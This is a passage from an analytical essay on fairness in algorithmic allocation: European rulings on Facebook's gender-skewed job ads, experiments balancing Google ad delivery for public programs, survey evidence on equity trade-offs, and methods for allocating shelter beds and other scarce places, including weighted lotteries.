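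The rules on evidence probably separate European from American law more than the missing number does. Under Article 19 of the directive, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court held that a claimant need not produce detailed statistics that are unavailable or difficult to get. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant has no right to the employer's file, but that a refusal to disclose anything may count towards the presumption. An American claimant such as Maria has to prove which practice caused the gap, using data that only Meta holds, whereas in Europe withholding that data may count against Meta.

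In *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique*, a set of training slides on European equality law, Lütz (2026) distinguishes effects that perpetuate stereotypes without clearly breaking the law from behavior that is measurably discriminatory. Lütz presents gendered ad delivery as a case for debate. The two equality bodies placed Facebook's job ads in the second category, but the audiences they considered were 94 and 97 percent one sex, which leaves open when a smaller skew crosses the line.

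### An open standard against a fixed limit

Companies can't easily game a rule that has no numerical threshold. The American settlement would have let Meta leave its largest housing ads uncorrected, or show an ad to no one in a small group. A European regulator could treat either pattern as a particular disadvantage. Under *Seymour-Smith*, it could also act on modest gaps that recur year after year, which a test of each ad's variance would miss.

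The rulings leave a company that wants to comply unsure what to do. Meta's American system needs a baseline and a tolerance before it can adjust bids, and the two European rulings set neither. It is unclear whether the audience for the mechanic ad should match all adults on Facebook, people looking for work, or trained mechanics, and whether reducing the share of men from 91 percent to 70 would neutralize the stereotyping. Employers have some interest in the answer too, because correction cut an ad's reach by about a tenth in Imana and colleagues' experiment.

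The rulings don't help with a case like the STEM ad. By number of showings against an even baseline, women were slightly less than four-fifths as likely as men to see it, a wider gap than in *Seymour-Smith*, but exposure rates differed by less than one percentage point. A European court could reasonably decide such a case either way.

The Dutch duty of care partly avoids the need for a numerical threshold, since Meta can meet it by monitoring its ads and acting on what it finds, whatever split results. But a company could report regularly on stereotyping and change very little, and without a number nobody could say that it had fallen short. An equality body could address this by publishing a figure for screening, as the American agencies did in 1978, and keeping the open standard for the final judgement.

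Racial skew would be even harder to address. The tests could detect skew only by sex and age, though Bannor suspects that ethnic origin also affects who sees the ads. European data-protection law also restricts estimating users' race, which Meta's American system depends on.

### What has followed

Neither ruling binds Meta. The Dutch Institute's decisions resemble court judgments but are advisory (*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, 2025). A Dutch court hearing the same dispute would have to consider the Institute's findings, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who works on artificial intelligence, said in that report that the Dutch ruling could lead to fines from the country's data-protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm.

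The French authority has a little more leverage. If a company ignores its recommendations, the authority can order it to act by a set date. If the company still doesn't comply, the authority can name it in a special report in the government's official journal, but can't fine it for non-compliance. The authority can also submit its analysis to a court hearing a case, which it did 120 times in 2025.

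The three months ran out in January 2026. Meta does not seem to have announced any change to how it delivers job ads in Europe, and the French authority does not seem to have issued an order or a special report. No court case over the ads seems to have begun. In the October 2026 interview, Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent, the first time a big technology company had to answer under a European country's equal-treatment law, but did not mention a lawsuit to enforce it. Global Witness and its partners also complained to the French and Dutch data-protection authorities in 2023, but neither authority seems to have published a decision.

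In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram under the EU's Digital Services Act, in a case that the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom brought over users' control of their feeds. An appeal court upheld the order in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros, and Meta has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). The case was not about job ads, but it suggests that a Dutch court would be willing to enforce a ruling against the company.

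The European Commission does not appear to have opened a case on skewed job ads. The EU's AI Act may eventually matter more. It classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those meant to place targeted job ads, and requires their providers to check training data for bias and correct it. Providers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose where strictly necessary, which would ease the problem with race. Meta could argue that its ad system is general and not meant for recruitment. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted for these obligations to apply from December 2, 2027, subject to negotiation with the member states.

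## Public-benefit and small-business ads: what closing a small gap costs

The audiences in the Dutch and French cases were so lopsided that neither body needed a threshold to judge them. The state agency wanted its business-support ads to reach men and women equally, but about 55 percent of the showings went to men, a gap that is much harder to judge. Corpus and Koenecke measured that gap over 31 weeks and then tried to close it.

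### A 55–45 split on Google Search

The agency was promoting a government website with information about taxes, grants and advice for business owners. From April to November 2024, a marketing firm ran the ads on Google Search, where they appeared to people in the state who searched for business terms. The firm ran two campaigns with the same wording, keywords and average budget ($65 a day each). Google's automatic bidding was set to maximize clicks in one campaign and, in the other, "conversions", meaning visitors who went on to click a useful link on the website.

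Google labels each user male, female or unknown. Corpus and Koenecke set the unknown users aside and divided the showings to men by the showings to men and women together. In the campaign that maximized clicks the male share was 0.550, with a 99 percent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) of 0.548 to 0.554. They call a campaign balanced if that interval includes 0.5, so this one was skewed. Other tests give different answers:

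| Test | Result for the clicks campaign | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three standard deviations | About 37 from an even split | Clear disparity |
| Four-fifths ratio | Women 0.82 times as likely as men to see the ad | Just passes |
| 10 percent limit in Meta's housing settlement | 5 points from the baseline | Passes easily |
| 5 percent limit in the same settlement | 5.0 or 5.1 points | Depends on rounding |

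The first row assumes about 140,000 showings to users with a known sex, an estimate derived from the study's other figures. The last row is uncertain because the study's appendix gives the male share as 55.12 percent, which would put the ad just over the limit. The gap was also steady from week to week, which would count against the ad under *Seymour-Smith*. None of these rules governs the agency's ads, but if a regulator borrowed one, the verdict would depend mostly on which rule it chose.

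The web-traffic company SimilarWeb estimates that 58 percent of Google's users are men. Against that baseline, women were 1.13 times as likely as men to see the ad, so the ad skewed toward women rather than men. But the agency based its 50–50 target on the state's population, not on Google's users.

The campaign that maximized conversions leaned slightly toward women, with a male share of 0.486. This gap is also statistically clear, though men were 0.95 times as likely as women to see the ad. Corpus and Koenecke suspect that the bidding goal explains the difference, because men clicked on the ad more often but women who saw it were slightly more likely to use the website. They can't confirm this without access to Google's auctions.

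Together, the two campaigns reached an audience that was roughly 53 percent men, by the same kind of estimate, with a ratio of about 0.88. An auditor who judged the agency's outreach as a whole would be less worried than one who judged each campaign separately. The agency could perhaps have narrowed the gap just by moving money from the first campaign to the second, without targeting anyone by sex.

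### Users of unknown sex

Corpus and Koenecke instead split the budget, the method Imana and colleagues had tried on Meta. Google lets an advertiser target men or women, but not users of unknown gender alone, so a simple two-way split leaves those users out. Many of them search without logging in. They are also more likely to be non-binary or to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low income, so a public agency has good reason not to exclude them.

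The researchers found a way around this. An advertiser can exclude one sex, which leaves the other sex plus the unknown users. For six weeks in January and February 2025 they alternated between two arrangements, changing the days and hours of each:

- one campaign for women, and one for men and unknown users
- one campaign for men, and one for women and unknown users

Half of the money went to the campaigns aimed at each sex. The two arrangements never ran at the same time, so the agency did not bid against itself.

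Users of unknown gender also make the original gap harder to measure. If they received a quarter of the showings and 58 percent of them were men, the true male share would be 55.8 percent and the female-to-male ratio 0.79, below four-fifths. If half of them were men, the ratio would be 0.86. Corpus and Koenecke ran simulations with several such assumptions. Under most of them, the split budget still came closer to balance than the original campaign, but assuming the unknown users were mostly men raised the estimated skew.

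### What the split budget bought

| Campaign | Male share of showings | 99 percent interval | Women's likelihood of seeing the ad, relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, original | 0.550 | 0.548–0.554 | 0.82 |
| Clicks, split with unknown users | 0.547 | 0.533–0.561 | 0.83 |
| Clicks, single-sex targeting | 0.522 | 0.510–0.534 | 0.92 |
| Conversions, original | 0.486 | 0.480–0.491 | 1.06 |
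| Conversions, split with unknown users | 0.494 | 0.478–0.511 | 1.02 |
| Conversions, single-sex targeting | 0.526 | 0.508–0.543 | 0.90 |

Corpus and Koenecke calculate that, at the scale of the original clicks campaign, the version with unknown users would have reached about 400 more women, and single-sex targeting over 4,000 more. They recommend the version with unknown users as a middle ground between cost and balance. The evidence for it in the clicks campaign is thin, because the interval around 0.547 includes the original 0.550, so the improvement may be chance. Single-sex targeting clearly reduced the skew in that campaign, but in the conversions campaign it replaced a small tilt toward women with a larger one toward men.

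The overshoot probably comes from price. Under single-sex targeting, the agency spent almost exactly half its money on each sex, yet men got 52.2 percent of the showings in the clicks campaign, which implies that a showing to a woman cost about 10 percent more. Spending 52 percent of the budget on women would have evened out the showings if prices had stayed the same. Corpus and Koenecke advise advertisers to keep adjusting the split as prices change.

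Narrower targeting also raised the cost per thousand showings, and single-sex targeting was the most expensive of the three. The figures of 400 and 4,000 assume as many showings as before, which a fixed budget might not buy. Single-sex targeting raised women's share of showings from 45 to 47.8 percent, so if total showings to men and women fell by more than 6 percent, fewer women would see the ad than before. With unknown users included, women's share rose only to 45.3 percent, and a fall of less than 1 percent would cancel the gain. Excluding unknown users frees some money for showing the ad to everyone else, because the ad is no longer shown to them.

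So an agency with a 55–45 split and no extra money might do better to leave the split alone or spend its ad budget offline. Corpus and Koenecke cite Georgia's Pathways to Coverage, a health-insurance program that missed its enrollment targets despite hundreds of thousands of dollars in Google and Meta ads. Outside reviewers suggested working through libraries and faith groups instead.

### Spanish speakers and California's food benefit

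The trade-off is easier to see when the gap is larger. Koenecke had earlier studied ads for GetCalFresh, a website where Californians could apply for food benefits under SNAP, the federal program once called food stamps. The nonprofit Code for America ran the site and found most of its applicants through online ads. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) reports that 23 percent of adults below the poverty line in San Diego County mainly speak Spanish, while Spanish speakers made up about 7 percent of the people who applied through the ads. A poor Spanish speaker was about a quarter as likely as other poor adults to apply this way.

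Ad delivery may not account for all of that shortfall. The poverty line only approximates eligibility, and immigration status disqualifies some poor people. Others qualify but are afraid to apply. In a Massachusetts survey cited in Modern Farmer's *Making SNAP Recruitment More Equitable Across Language Barriers* (2023), 30.4 percent of Latino respondents worried that applying would affect their immigration status.

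To measure the cost of reaching more Spanish speakers, the researchers ran English and Spanish versions of the same search ads in alternating four-hour blocks in autumn 2020. When they set Google's software to get the most applications, an application from the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much as one from the English campaign. When they set it to target a fixed cost per application, the Spanish campaign was 1.4 times as expensive. The researchers think one reason may be that fewer people search for these terms in Spanish, but they couldn't test this.

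GetCalFresh spent roughly $400 a day on these ads in San Diego. The table shows what that money would buy at the higher price. The first, second and last rows are the researchers' estimates, and the others are calculated the same way.

| Share of budget for Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants a day | Spanish-speaking applicants a day | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
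| None | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8 percent |
| 20 percent | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14 percent |
| 33 percent | 26 | 6 | 33 | 19 percent |
| 42 percent | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23 percent |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65 percent |

Matching the 23 percent benchmark would add four Spanish-speaking applicants a day but lose twelve English-speaking ones, who are also poor and need the food. The total would fall by a fifth. Stopping at 19 percent, where Spanish speakers' relative likelihood of applying reaches four-fifths, would prevent between one and two of those lost applications each day. The benefit of stopping short of parity can therefore be measured and weighed against the remaining gap.

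### What people would give up for a more equal reach

Koenecke and colleagues then asked Americans which allocation they preferred. They recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats online, half of them men and half women, and kept the 1,532 who passed checks on attention and understanding. They randomly assigned each person to one of five exchange rates between English and Spanish speakers. Two rates came from the ad experiments: a "low" rate of three English speakers for each Spanish speaker and a "high" rate of six. (The researchers present the daily figures in the table as the high rate, but those figures work out to only about three.) The researchers made up the other three rates, including two in which English speakers cost more to reach than Spanish speakers.

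Each respondent saw six ways to spend the same budget and chose between them two at a time, in all 15 possible pairs. The option a person chose most often counted as the favorite, and ties went to the option with fewer Spanish speakers. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the US population. These are the shares whose favorite was the option with the most total applicants:

| Exchange rate | Democrats | Republicans |
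|---|---|---|
| Three English speakers for one Spanish speaker | 26 percent | 46 percent |
| Six English speakers for one Spanish speaker | 27 percent | 48 percent |

Everyone else preferred to give up at least some applicants for a more equal mix. Among Democrats, the option nearest to 23 percent Spanish speakers won the most comparisons. Republicans' choices were more evenly spread, and since only 157 Republicans were in the six-to-one group, the 48 percent in that group is not statistically distinguishable from half. When choosing only between the largest total and the option nearest 23 percent, 58 percent of Republicans in that group chose the largest total, compared with 37 percent of Democrats. Many Republicans would accept losing some applicants for a more equal mix, but not as many as parity would require.

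The result reversed when the researchers asked whether people would rather recruit one Spanish-speaking applicant or several English-speaking ones (three for some respondents, six for others). Majorities in both parties chose the English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues argue that this question doesn't reflect an advertiser's decision, because a budget affects the mix of a whole population. People may reasonably prefer to help six strangers over one and still object to a program that hardly reaches a group making up a quarter of the poor. That seems right, but it also means that an official could get either answer by choosing the question.

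The three-to-one and six-to-one groups gave nearly the same answers, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a number from the survey. If people were weighing lost applicants against balance, doubling the price should have moved more of them toward the option with the most applicants overall. They may have been expressing a general preference for balance, or picking the option near the 23 percent benchmark the researchers had given them. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (Meier, 2023) found that people usually judge such matters intuitively, without explicit trade-offs.

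Some of the Republican preference for the largest total also seems to be a preference for English speakers. In the invented cases where English speakers were the expensive group, Republicans were still the most likely to favor enrolling as many of them as possible. Respondents who did not favor the largest total may have wanted to please the researchers or to back an underdog.

In response to the result, GetCalFresh moved its ad budget to raise the share of Spanish speakers to roughly the 23 percent benchmark. The site stopped passing on new applications after September 30, 2025, because California's own portal had replaced it, according to LSNC's *GetCalFresh sunset*.

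### Whether a poll should set the threshold

An advertiser with a fixed budget has to decide how much total reach to give up for more equal reach, and one that accepts the cheapest conversions has decided to give up none. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) proposes making that choice explicit. People with a stake in a program say how much they value each outcome and how much they dislike unequal spending between groups. Software then searches for the allocation that maximizes the value of the outcomes minus a penalty for unequal spending. A survey could set the size of the penalty. The method has no fixed tolerance for skew, so it closes a gap that costs little to close but may leave an expensive one of the same size.

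Closing a gap can require only a small loss in efficiency. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues imagine a city that pays for rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. The most efficient plan gets 730 more people to their hearings and gives about 30 percent of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides would get 20 fewer people to their hearings. Of the 144 Americans polled, 19 percent chose the most efficient plan. The researchers treat such preferences as only one input to a decision, and they warn that it is hard to say whose preferences should count.

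Public opinion should also count because the experts disagree. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, discuss surveys about how self-driving cars should behave in a crash. They would screen public attitudes for bias, test them against ethical principles, and give them more weight where reasonable people disagree. They reject simply following the majority, since majorities have held plainly prejudiced views, and they reject leaving the matter to moral theorists, whose intuitions may be just as unreliable and far less representative. Reasonable people seem able to disagree about how many English-speaking applicants to give up for one Spanish speaker, but not about whether to exclude Spanish speakers because voters resent them.

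The main objection is that a majority can't vote away a person's rights. Ronald Dworkin (1977), in *Taking Rights Seriously*, distinguishes rights from collective goals. A right to some opportunity counts in favor of a decision that protects it even if the decision serves no other aim. A collective goal allows one person to get less because the community as a whole gets more. If a Spanish speaker has a right to an equal chance of hearing about food benefits, it doesn't matter that 48 percent of Republicans, or 80 percent of everybody, would prefer the larger total.

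Dworkin also distrusted the kind of preference the survey collected. In BLTC Research's summary, he argued that a government adding up what people want should count personal preferences, which concern what people get themselves, but not external preferences, which concern what others get. Most respondents were choosing how to treat other people, so his objection applies to the majority who favored Spanish speakers as much as to the minority who didn't. The researchers found little difference between people who had received SNAP and people who hadn't, or between Hispanic Spanish speakers and others, but they ran the survey only in English.

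In *Waldron on Democracy*, Jeremy Waldron objects to theorists of rights who portray ordinary voters as selfish predators. The California survey answers give him some support, since many English speakers were willing to give up places for a minority. But in the same survey, only 12 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported affirmative action in the workplace, so a poll about job ads might come out quite differently.

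How much the objection matters depends on whether equal reach is a right or a goal. Dworkin treats preventing any ethnic group from falling far behind as a possible collective goal, and the targets in California and in the business-ad campaign seem to fit that description. Qualified applicants have a claim to the food benefit itself, but it would be odd to say each has a right to see a particular Google ad. A nonprofit that asks the public how to divide its ad budget doesn't deprive anyone of something they were owed. With a housing ad, a person turned away because of race already has a legal claim, and a poll could at most persuade Congress to change the law.

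## Shelter beds and other scarce places allotted by algorithm

A Californian who never saw a GetCalFresh ad could still apply for food benefits and, if she qualified, get them. But a city with 100 free shelter beds and 400 people who need one has to turn 300 away. If an algorithm picks the 100, skew against one group leaves more of its members without a bed. Skew does more harm here than in ads, but officials still have to decide what to compare each group's share of beds with and how large a shortfall to accept.

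### Homeless households in St. Louis

Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, asked whether a city could match homeless households to services better by predicting how each household would fare. Their records cover 10,043 households that entered the homeless system of one metropolitan area between October 2009 and December 2012. Kube and Fowler (2023) identify the city as St. Louis. Local agencies served eligible households first come, first served, with four services:

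- **Emergency shelter:** a short stay for people with nowhere else to go
- **Transitional housing:** up to 24 months in shared housing, with a case manager
- **Rapid rehousing:** up to 24 months of help with rent, without a case manager
- **Homelessness prevention:** one-off, short-term help for households about to lose their homes

The researchers counted a household as returning if it asked for help again within two years of leaving the system. They then worked in four steps:

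1. They trained a statistical model on the service each household got and on facts such as its income, disabilities, previous residence and calls to the homeless hotline.
2. For every household, they used the model to predict the chance of a return after each of the services open to it, including those it never got.
3. They took the number of households that entered each service in a given week as that service's capacity.
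4. Software then reassigned each week's households within those capacities. If p(i, j) is household i's predicted chance of returning after service j, the software looked for the assignment with the smallest sum of p(i, j) over all households.

For the services that households really got, the model predicted 2,855 returns, close to the 2,765 that occurred. For the best reassignment it predicted 2,611, which is 244 fewer, or 8.5 percent. (The paper gives 5.57 percent, but that figure compares predicted returns after the reassignment with actual returns before it.) The researchers also tried a version in which no household's predicted chance of returning could rise by more than five percentage points:

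| | Best reassignment | With the five-point cap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted returns | 2,611 | 2,644 |
| Households better off | 3,522 (35 percent) | 2,619 (26 percent) |
| Households unchanged | 4,388 (44 percent) | 5,746 (57 percent) |
| Households worse off | 2,133 (21 percent) | 1,678 (17 percent) |

The total improves because the gains are bigger than the losses. Households that the software moved from shelter to prevention became 12 points less likely to return, on average, while those it moved from prevention to shelter became 3 points more likely. With the cap, the city could avoid the worst individual losses and keep 86 percent of the improvement.

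The five-point cap protects each household, whereas the limit in Meta's housing settlement applied to an ad's audience as a whole. But the cap measures harm against whatever the household got under first come, first served, and the researchers assume for this purpose that the original assignment was fair. That assumption is doubtful, because the households that lost had more children but also a higher average income, $2,009 a month compared with $872 for those that gained. A cap on losses therefore partly protects people who were better off to begin with. Kube and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether the losses fall more heavily on particular groups.

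All of these gains are predictions, since no households were actually reassigned. Agencies had not assigned services at random, so households in prevention may have differed from those in shelters in ways the records don't show. The estimate is also unstable. An earlier version of the study, *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* by Kube, Das and Fowler, predicted 27 percent fewer returns among 5,095 households, with about as many households worse off (1,662) as better off (1,690). The later version has nearly twice as many households and about half as many variables, and it rules out prevention for households that did not qualify for it. If changes like these can shrink the gain by two-thirds, a city shouldn't count on either figure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites the households that would be worse off as a reason for people, not software, to make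 the final decision.

### Four ways to share 100 places

Minimizing returns to homelessness is only one possible goal. Suppose a city has 100 places and two groups of 500 people each. In group A, 100 people need a place, 80 of them moderately and 20 severely. In group B, 300 people need one, 120 of them moderately and 180 severely. A place lowers the chance of being homeless next year from 50 to 10 percent for a person in moderate need and from 90 to 60 percent for a person in severe need.

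Let m be the number of people in a group, c the number in need and v the number of places the group gets. The city could then follow any of these rules:

- **Equal rates (demographic parity):** v ÷ m is the same for both groups.
- **Equal chances for equally needy people (equal opportunity):** v ÷ c is the same for both groups.
- **Greatest total benefit:** places go to the people whose risk would fall the most, which here means those in moderate need (40 points against 30).
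- **Priority to the worst off:** places go to the people with the highest risk if they get no help.

If the city gives places only to people in need, and draws lots whenever a rule doesn't decide between them, the results are:

| Rule | Places for A and B | Chance of a place for a person in need, A and B | Cases of homelessness prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 50 and 50 | 50 and 17 percent | 36 |
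| Equal chances | 25 and 75 | 25 and 25 percent | 35 |
| Greatest total benefit | 40 and 60 | 40 and 20 percent | 40 |
| Priority to the worst off | 10 and 90 | 10 and 30 percent | 30 |

The greatest-benefit rule leaves everyone in severe need without a place, and the priority rule leaves out everyone in moderate need. Moral theories differ on which is worse.

An auditor who applied the four-fifths ratio to whole groups would fail the plan that gives every person in need the same chance. Under that plan, 5 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B get places, a ratio of one third, which is far below four-fifths. The auditor would pass the equal-rates plan with a perfect ratio of 1, although it gives a needy person in B a third of the chance of a needy person in A.

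Who counts as equally needy is also a choice. In the equal-chances row, all 400 people do. If severe and moderate need count as different, the greatest-benefit and priority rules also treat equally needy people alike, because the city draws lots within each level of need. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), who studied homeless services among other cases, show that many reasonable definitions of a fair outcome cannot all hold at once when resources are scarce.

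### What scarcity does to a gap

Prioritizing one category of people can create a gap between groups that nobody considered. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) took shelter data from a large North American city and imagined that families got permanent housing before single adults. Refugee claimants were more common among the families. If the city could house only 5 percent of the people in shelters, 5.5 percent of refugee claimants and 4.4 percent of others would get a home. That gap is only about one percentage point, but it makes refugee claimants 26 percent more likely to get a home. When Moon and Guha instead reserved 70 percent of the homes for families and 30 percent for single adults, the relative gap fell to 13 percent.

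They think officials tend to see the one-point gap, while people in the queue see the 26 percent. As with small ad campaigns, the ratio depends heavily on the budget. If 40 percent of one group and 1 percent of another got a place, adding enough places to raise each rate by one point would cut the ratio from 40 to about 20. An official who had to keep the ratio under a limit might therefore do better to find more places than to change the algorithm.

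Adding places can also do more good than improving predictions. For *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) trained a model on records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long each would be out of work. The model explained only 15 percent of the variation, which is typical of such predictions. About 15 percent of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. If an employment office used the model to choose whom to help, it would reach 28 percent of these long-term cases with room for a tenth of all jobseekers, 56 percent with room for a quarter, and three-quarters with room for about 40 percent.

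They compare the two remedies with a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from more capacity ÷ gain from better prediction

"The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off" compares the gain from expanding capacity with the gain from an equal improvement in prediction, and expresses the comparison as a ratio. When the ratio is above 1, adding ten percentage points of capacity, for example, finds more of the worst-off people than explaining ten more points of the variation in outcomes would. In the paper's mathematical model, the ratio is usually above 1 unless the predictions explain almost nothing or almost everything, and the results on German unemployment data are broadly similar. The ratio leaves out costs, and ten points of capacity may cost far more than a better model. An agency can use the ratio to judge how much more it should be willing to pay for the extra capacity.

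Housing agencies often have only weak predictions. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, only 29 percent of the people a Los Angeles County model flagged as future homeless cases were flagged correctly. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) warns that if a model is less accurate for one group, a severe shortage can turn that difference into a large gap in who gets help. Agencies may sometimes do as well without predicting individual outcomes. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) reports a result by Shirali and colleagues that choosing individuals beats choosing whole units, such as neighborhoods, only when the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) examines a problem with waiting for better data, which is that the people in need change in the meantime.

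### Learning about need only from the people served

In the worked example, the city knew how many people in each group needed a place. Real agencies often know only how many people they served. If a city sends ten beds to a district and all ten are filled, at least ten people needed a bed, but the number could be 11 or 60. If it sends 40 beds and 31 are filled, it knows that 31 people needed one. The city therefore has the least information about need in the districts where it provides the fewest beds, and an estimate of need that is too low can persist for years.

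Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) study this problem, which they call censored feedback, in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*. They count an allocation as fair if the chance that a person in need gets a unit differs between groups by no more than a tolerance, α. If the agency can identify exactly who is in need, that chance is v ÷ c until everyone in need has a unit, and perfect fairness requires the equal-chances rule. If it can only hand out units at random within a group, the chance is v ÷ m, and perfect fairness requires equal rates. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how well the agency can recognize need.

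Elzayn and colleagues prove that, if the tolerance is very strict and the agency knows nothing in advance about how need varies, an algorithm can guarantee a fair result only by repeatedly sending each group in turn enough units for at least half its members, while other groups go short. The problem is easier if need follows a known kind of pattern. They assume a Poisson distribution, a standard model for daily counts of events. Their algorithm makes its best estimate of need each day, calculates the fairest efficient allocation from it, and updates the estimate. If that allocation would leave some group with nothing, the algorithm repeats the previous day's allocation, because sending a group no units gives no information about its need.

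They tested the method in a simulation of police patrols in Philadelphia, with officers as the scarce resource and reported crimes in 21 districts as the need. With 50 officers, a tolerance of ten percentage points did not reduce the number of crimes detected. This is a weak result because the districts reported about 564 crimes a day and 50 officers could catch at most 9 percent of them in this model, so a ten-point tolerance rules out almost nothing. The result for 400 officers is more informative, because they could catch up to 71 percent and a tolerance of only four points still did not reduce the number detected. Like a point limit on exposure rates, α is hard to interpret without knowing how scarce the resource is.

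Elzayn and colleagues apply the same idea to an employer who advertises for programmers and has a fixed number of impressions to spend. They count delivery as fair if a programmer's chance of seeing the ad doesn't depend on her demographic group. A platform learns how interested people are in an ad only from those it has shown the ad to. If it initially predicts that women won't click on the warehouse ad, it shows the ad to few women and gets little evidence that could correct the prediction. The comparison with shelter beds is imperfect, since the platform also observes how women respond to other ads. Exploration is also much cheaper for ads. In the tests of Meta's system, $20 bought about 1,500 impressions, so an employer could find out how a sample of women responds for about that much. A city that explores by sending spare beds to one district leaves people in another without them.

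### The case for drawing lots

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that an agency should not always give its places to the people with the highest scores. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that she get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a doctor who simply picks one overrides the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome adds that if equal claims call for equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. He therefore favors a weighted lottery, which gives everyone with a claim some chance and increases that chance with the strength of the claim.

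Machine learning strengthens the argument, they say, because a score only estimates a person's claim. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still rank the same person very differently. The same people may also be rejected everywhere. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring software. Suppose four employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all rely on one ranking, 75 percent of the applicants get no interview. If each employer draws lots separately, about 32 percent get none.

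A lottery sometimes gives the place to the wrong person. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that it would be very unfair if a patient who would otherwise lose a finger won the medicine over one who would otherwise die. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery. With 100 places, the 50 people with the strongest claims would each get one outright, and the next 100 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 50.

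One test of a partial lottery used Swiss data from 2003 and aimed to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3 percent of the time, and the lottery reduced that rate by only 0.8 percent. In a separate simulation with more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker fell by more than 20 percent, with a 2 percent loss in expected benefit.

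Jain and colleagues suggest that such a loss may not be real, since it lies within the uncertainty of the predictions. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that a decision-maker who can put probabilities on all the possible errors always has a non-random choice that does at least as well on average as a lottery. They favor lotteries when nobody can supply trustworthy probabilities and the aim is to do well in the worst case. If either of two applicants for one place might be the better choice, picking one outright may have no chance of being right, while a coin toss has a 50% chance whichever is better. So if an agency trusts its probabilities, the case for a lottery has to rest on applicants' claims or on the harm of being rejected everywhere, and the evidence for that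 harm comes mostly from simulations.

A lottery also inherits errors from the scores that set its weights. If a model underrates group B's needs, members of B get worse odds, though still some chance. Lotteries suit only some decisions. Jain and colleagues would not use one in a criminal trial, because a court must judge each defendant on the evidence, not against other defendants.

Research funders have gone furthest in using lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots for some grants in 2013, and the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation also choose at random among proposals above a quality threshold. Goldberg and colleagues criticize this method because a proposal can win over a clearly stronger one. The Swiss National Science Foundation accepts the clear winners, rejects the clear losers and draws lots only among proposals too close to the funding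 line to separate, which resembles the partial lottery.

Randomness has practical uses too. With a hard cutoff, an applicant just below the line gains a lot by slightly inflating a score. *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) points out that this temptation weakens when a small change in the score changes only the odds of getting a place. Continued randomization also helps with censored feedback, because some people with low scores get places and the agency can see how they fare.

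*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agency has more freedom in allocating places than its software suggests. There are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 who are equally qualified. Some of those choices produce smaller gaps between groups without lowering quality, and in a healthcare case study the usual methods of searching for less discriminatory models missed many of them. A gap that an agency could close without lowering quality is hard to excuse, even if it is small. American disparate-impact law reaches a similar result when a worker can identify an equally effective alternative.

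An ad auction also has a hard cutoff, which is why Maria narrowly missed seeing the warehouse ad. A platform could randomly let job ads win some of the auctions they would have narrowly lost. Some women like Maria would then see the ad, and the platform would learn whether they click. The argument from claims is harder to apply to ads, because a claim to see an ad is much less plausible than a claim to a bed.

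## When an unequal chance of seeing an opportunity wrongs someone

Unlike someone turned away from a shelter, Maria doesn't know what she has lost, because she never saw the warehouse ad. She probably wouldn't have got the job even if she had seen it. Whether the skew wronged her depends partly on how much she lost, and one person loses close to nothing by missing one ad.

### From a missed ad to a lost job

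The warehouse ad reached 12,000 men and 8,000 women, so it missed 2,000 women whom an even split would have reached. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of people who see the ad click on it, 10 percent of those people apply, and the employer hires 5 percent of applicants. The 2,000 women would have made 20 clicks and two applications, and the employer would have hired 0.1 of them on average. If 1,000 employers ran ads like this one, women would miss out on about 100 jobs.

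At these rates one viewer in 20,000 gets a job, so each ad fills one vacancy, and the skew lowers the chance that a woman fills it from 50 percent to 40. The table repeats the calculation for other splits, with 1,000 ads that each reach 20,000 people:

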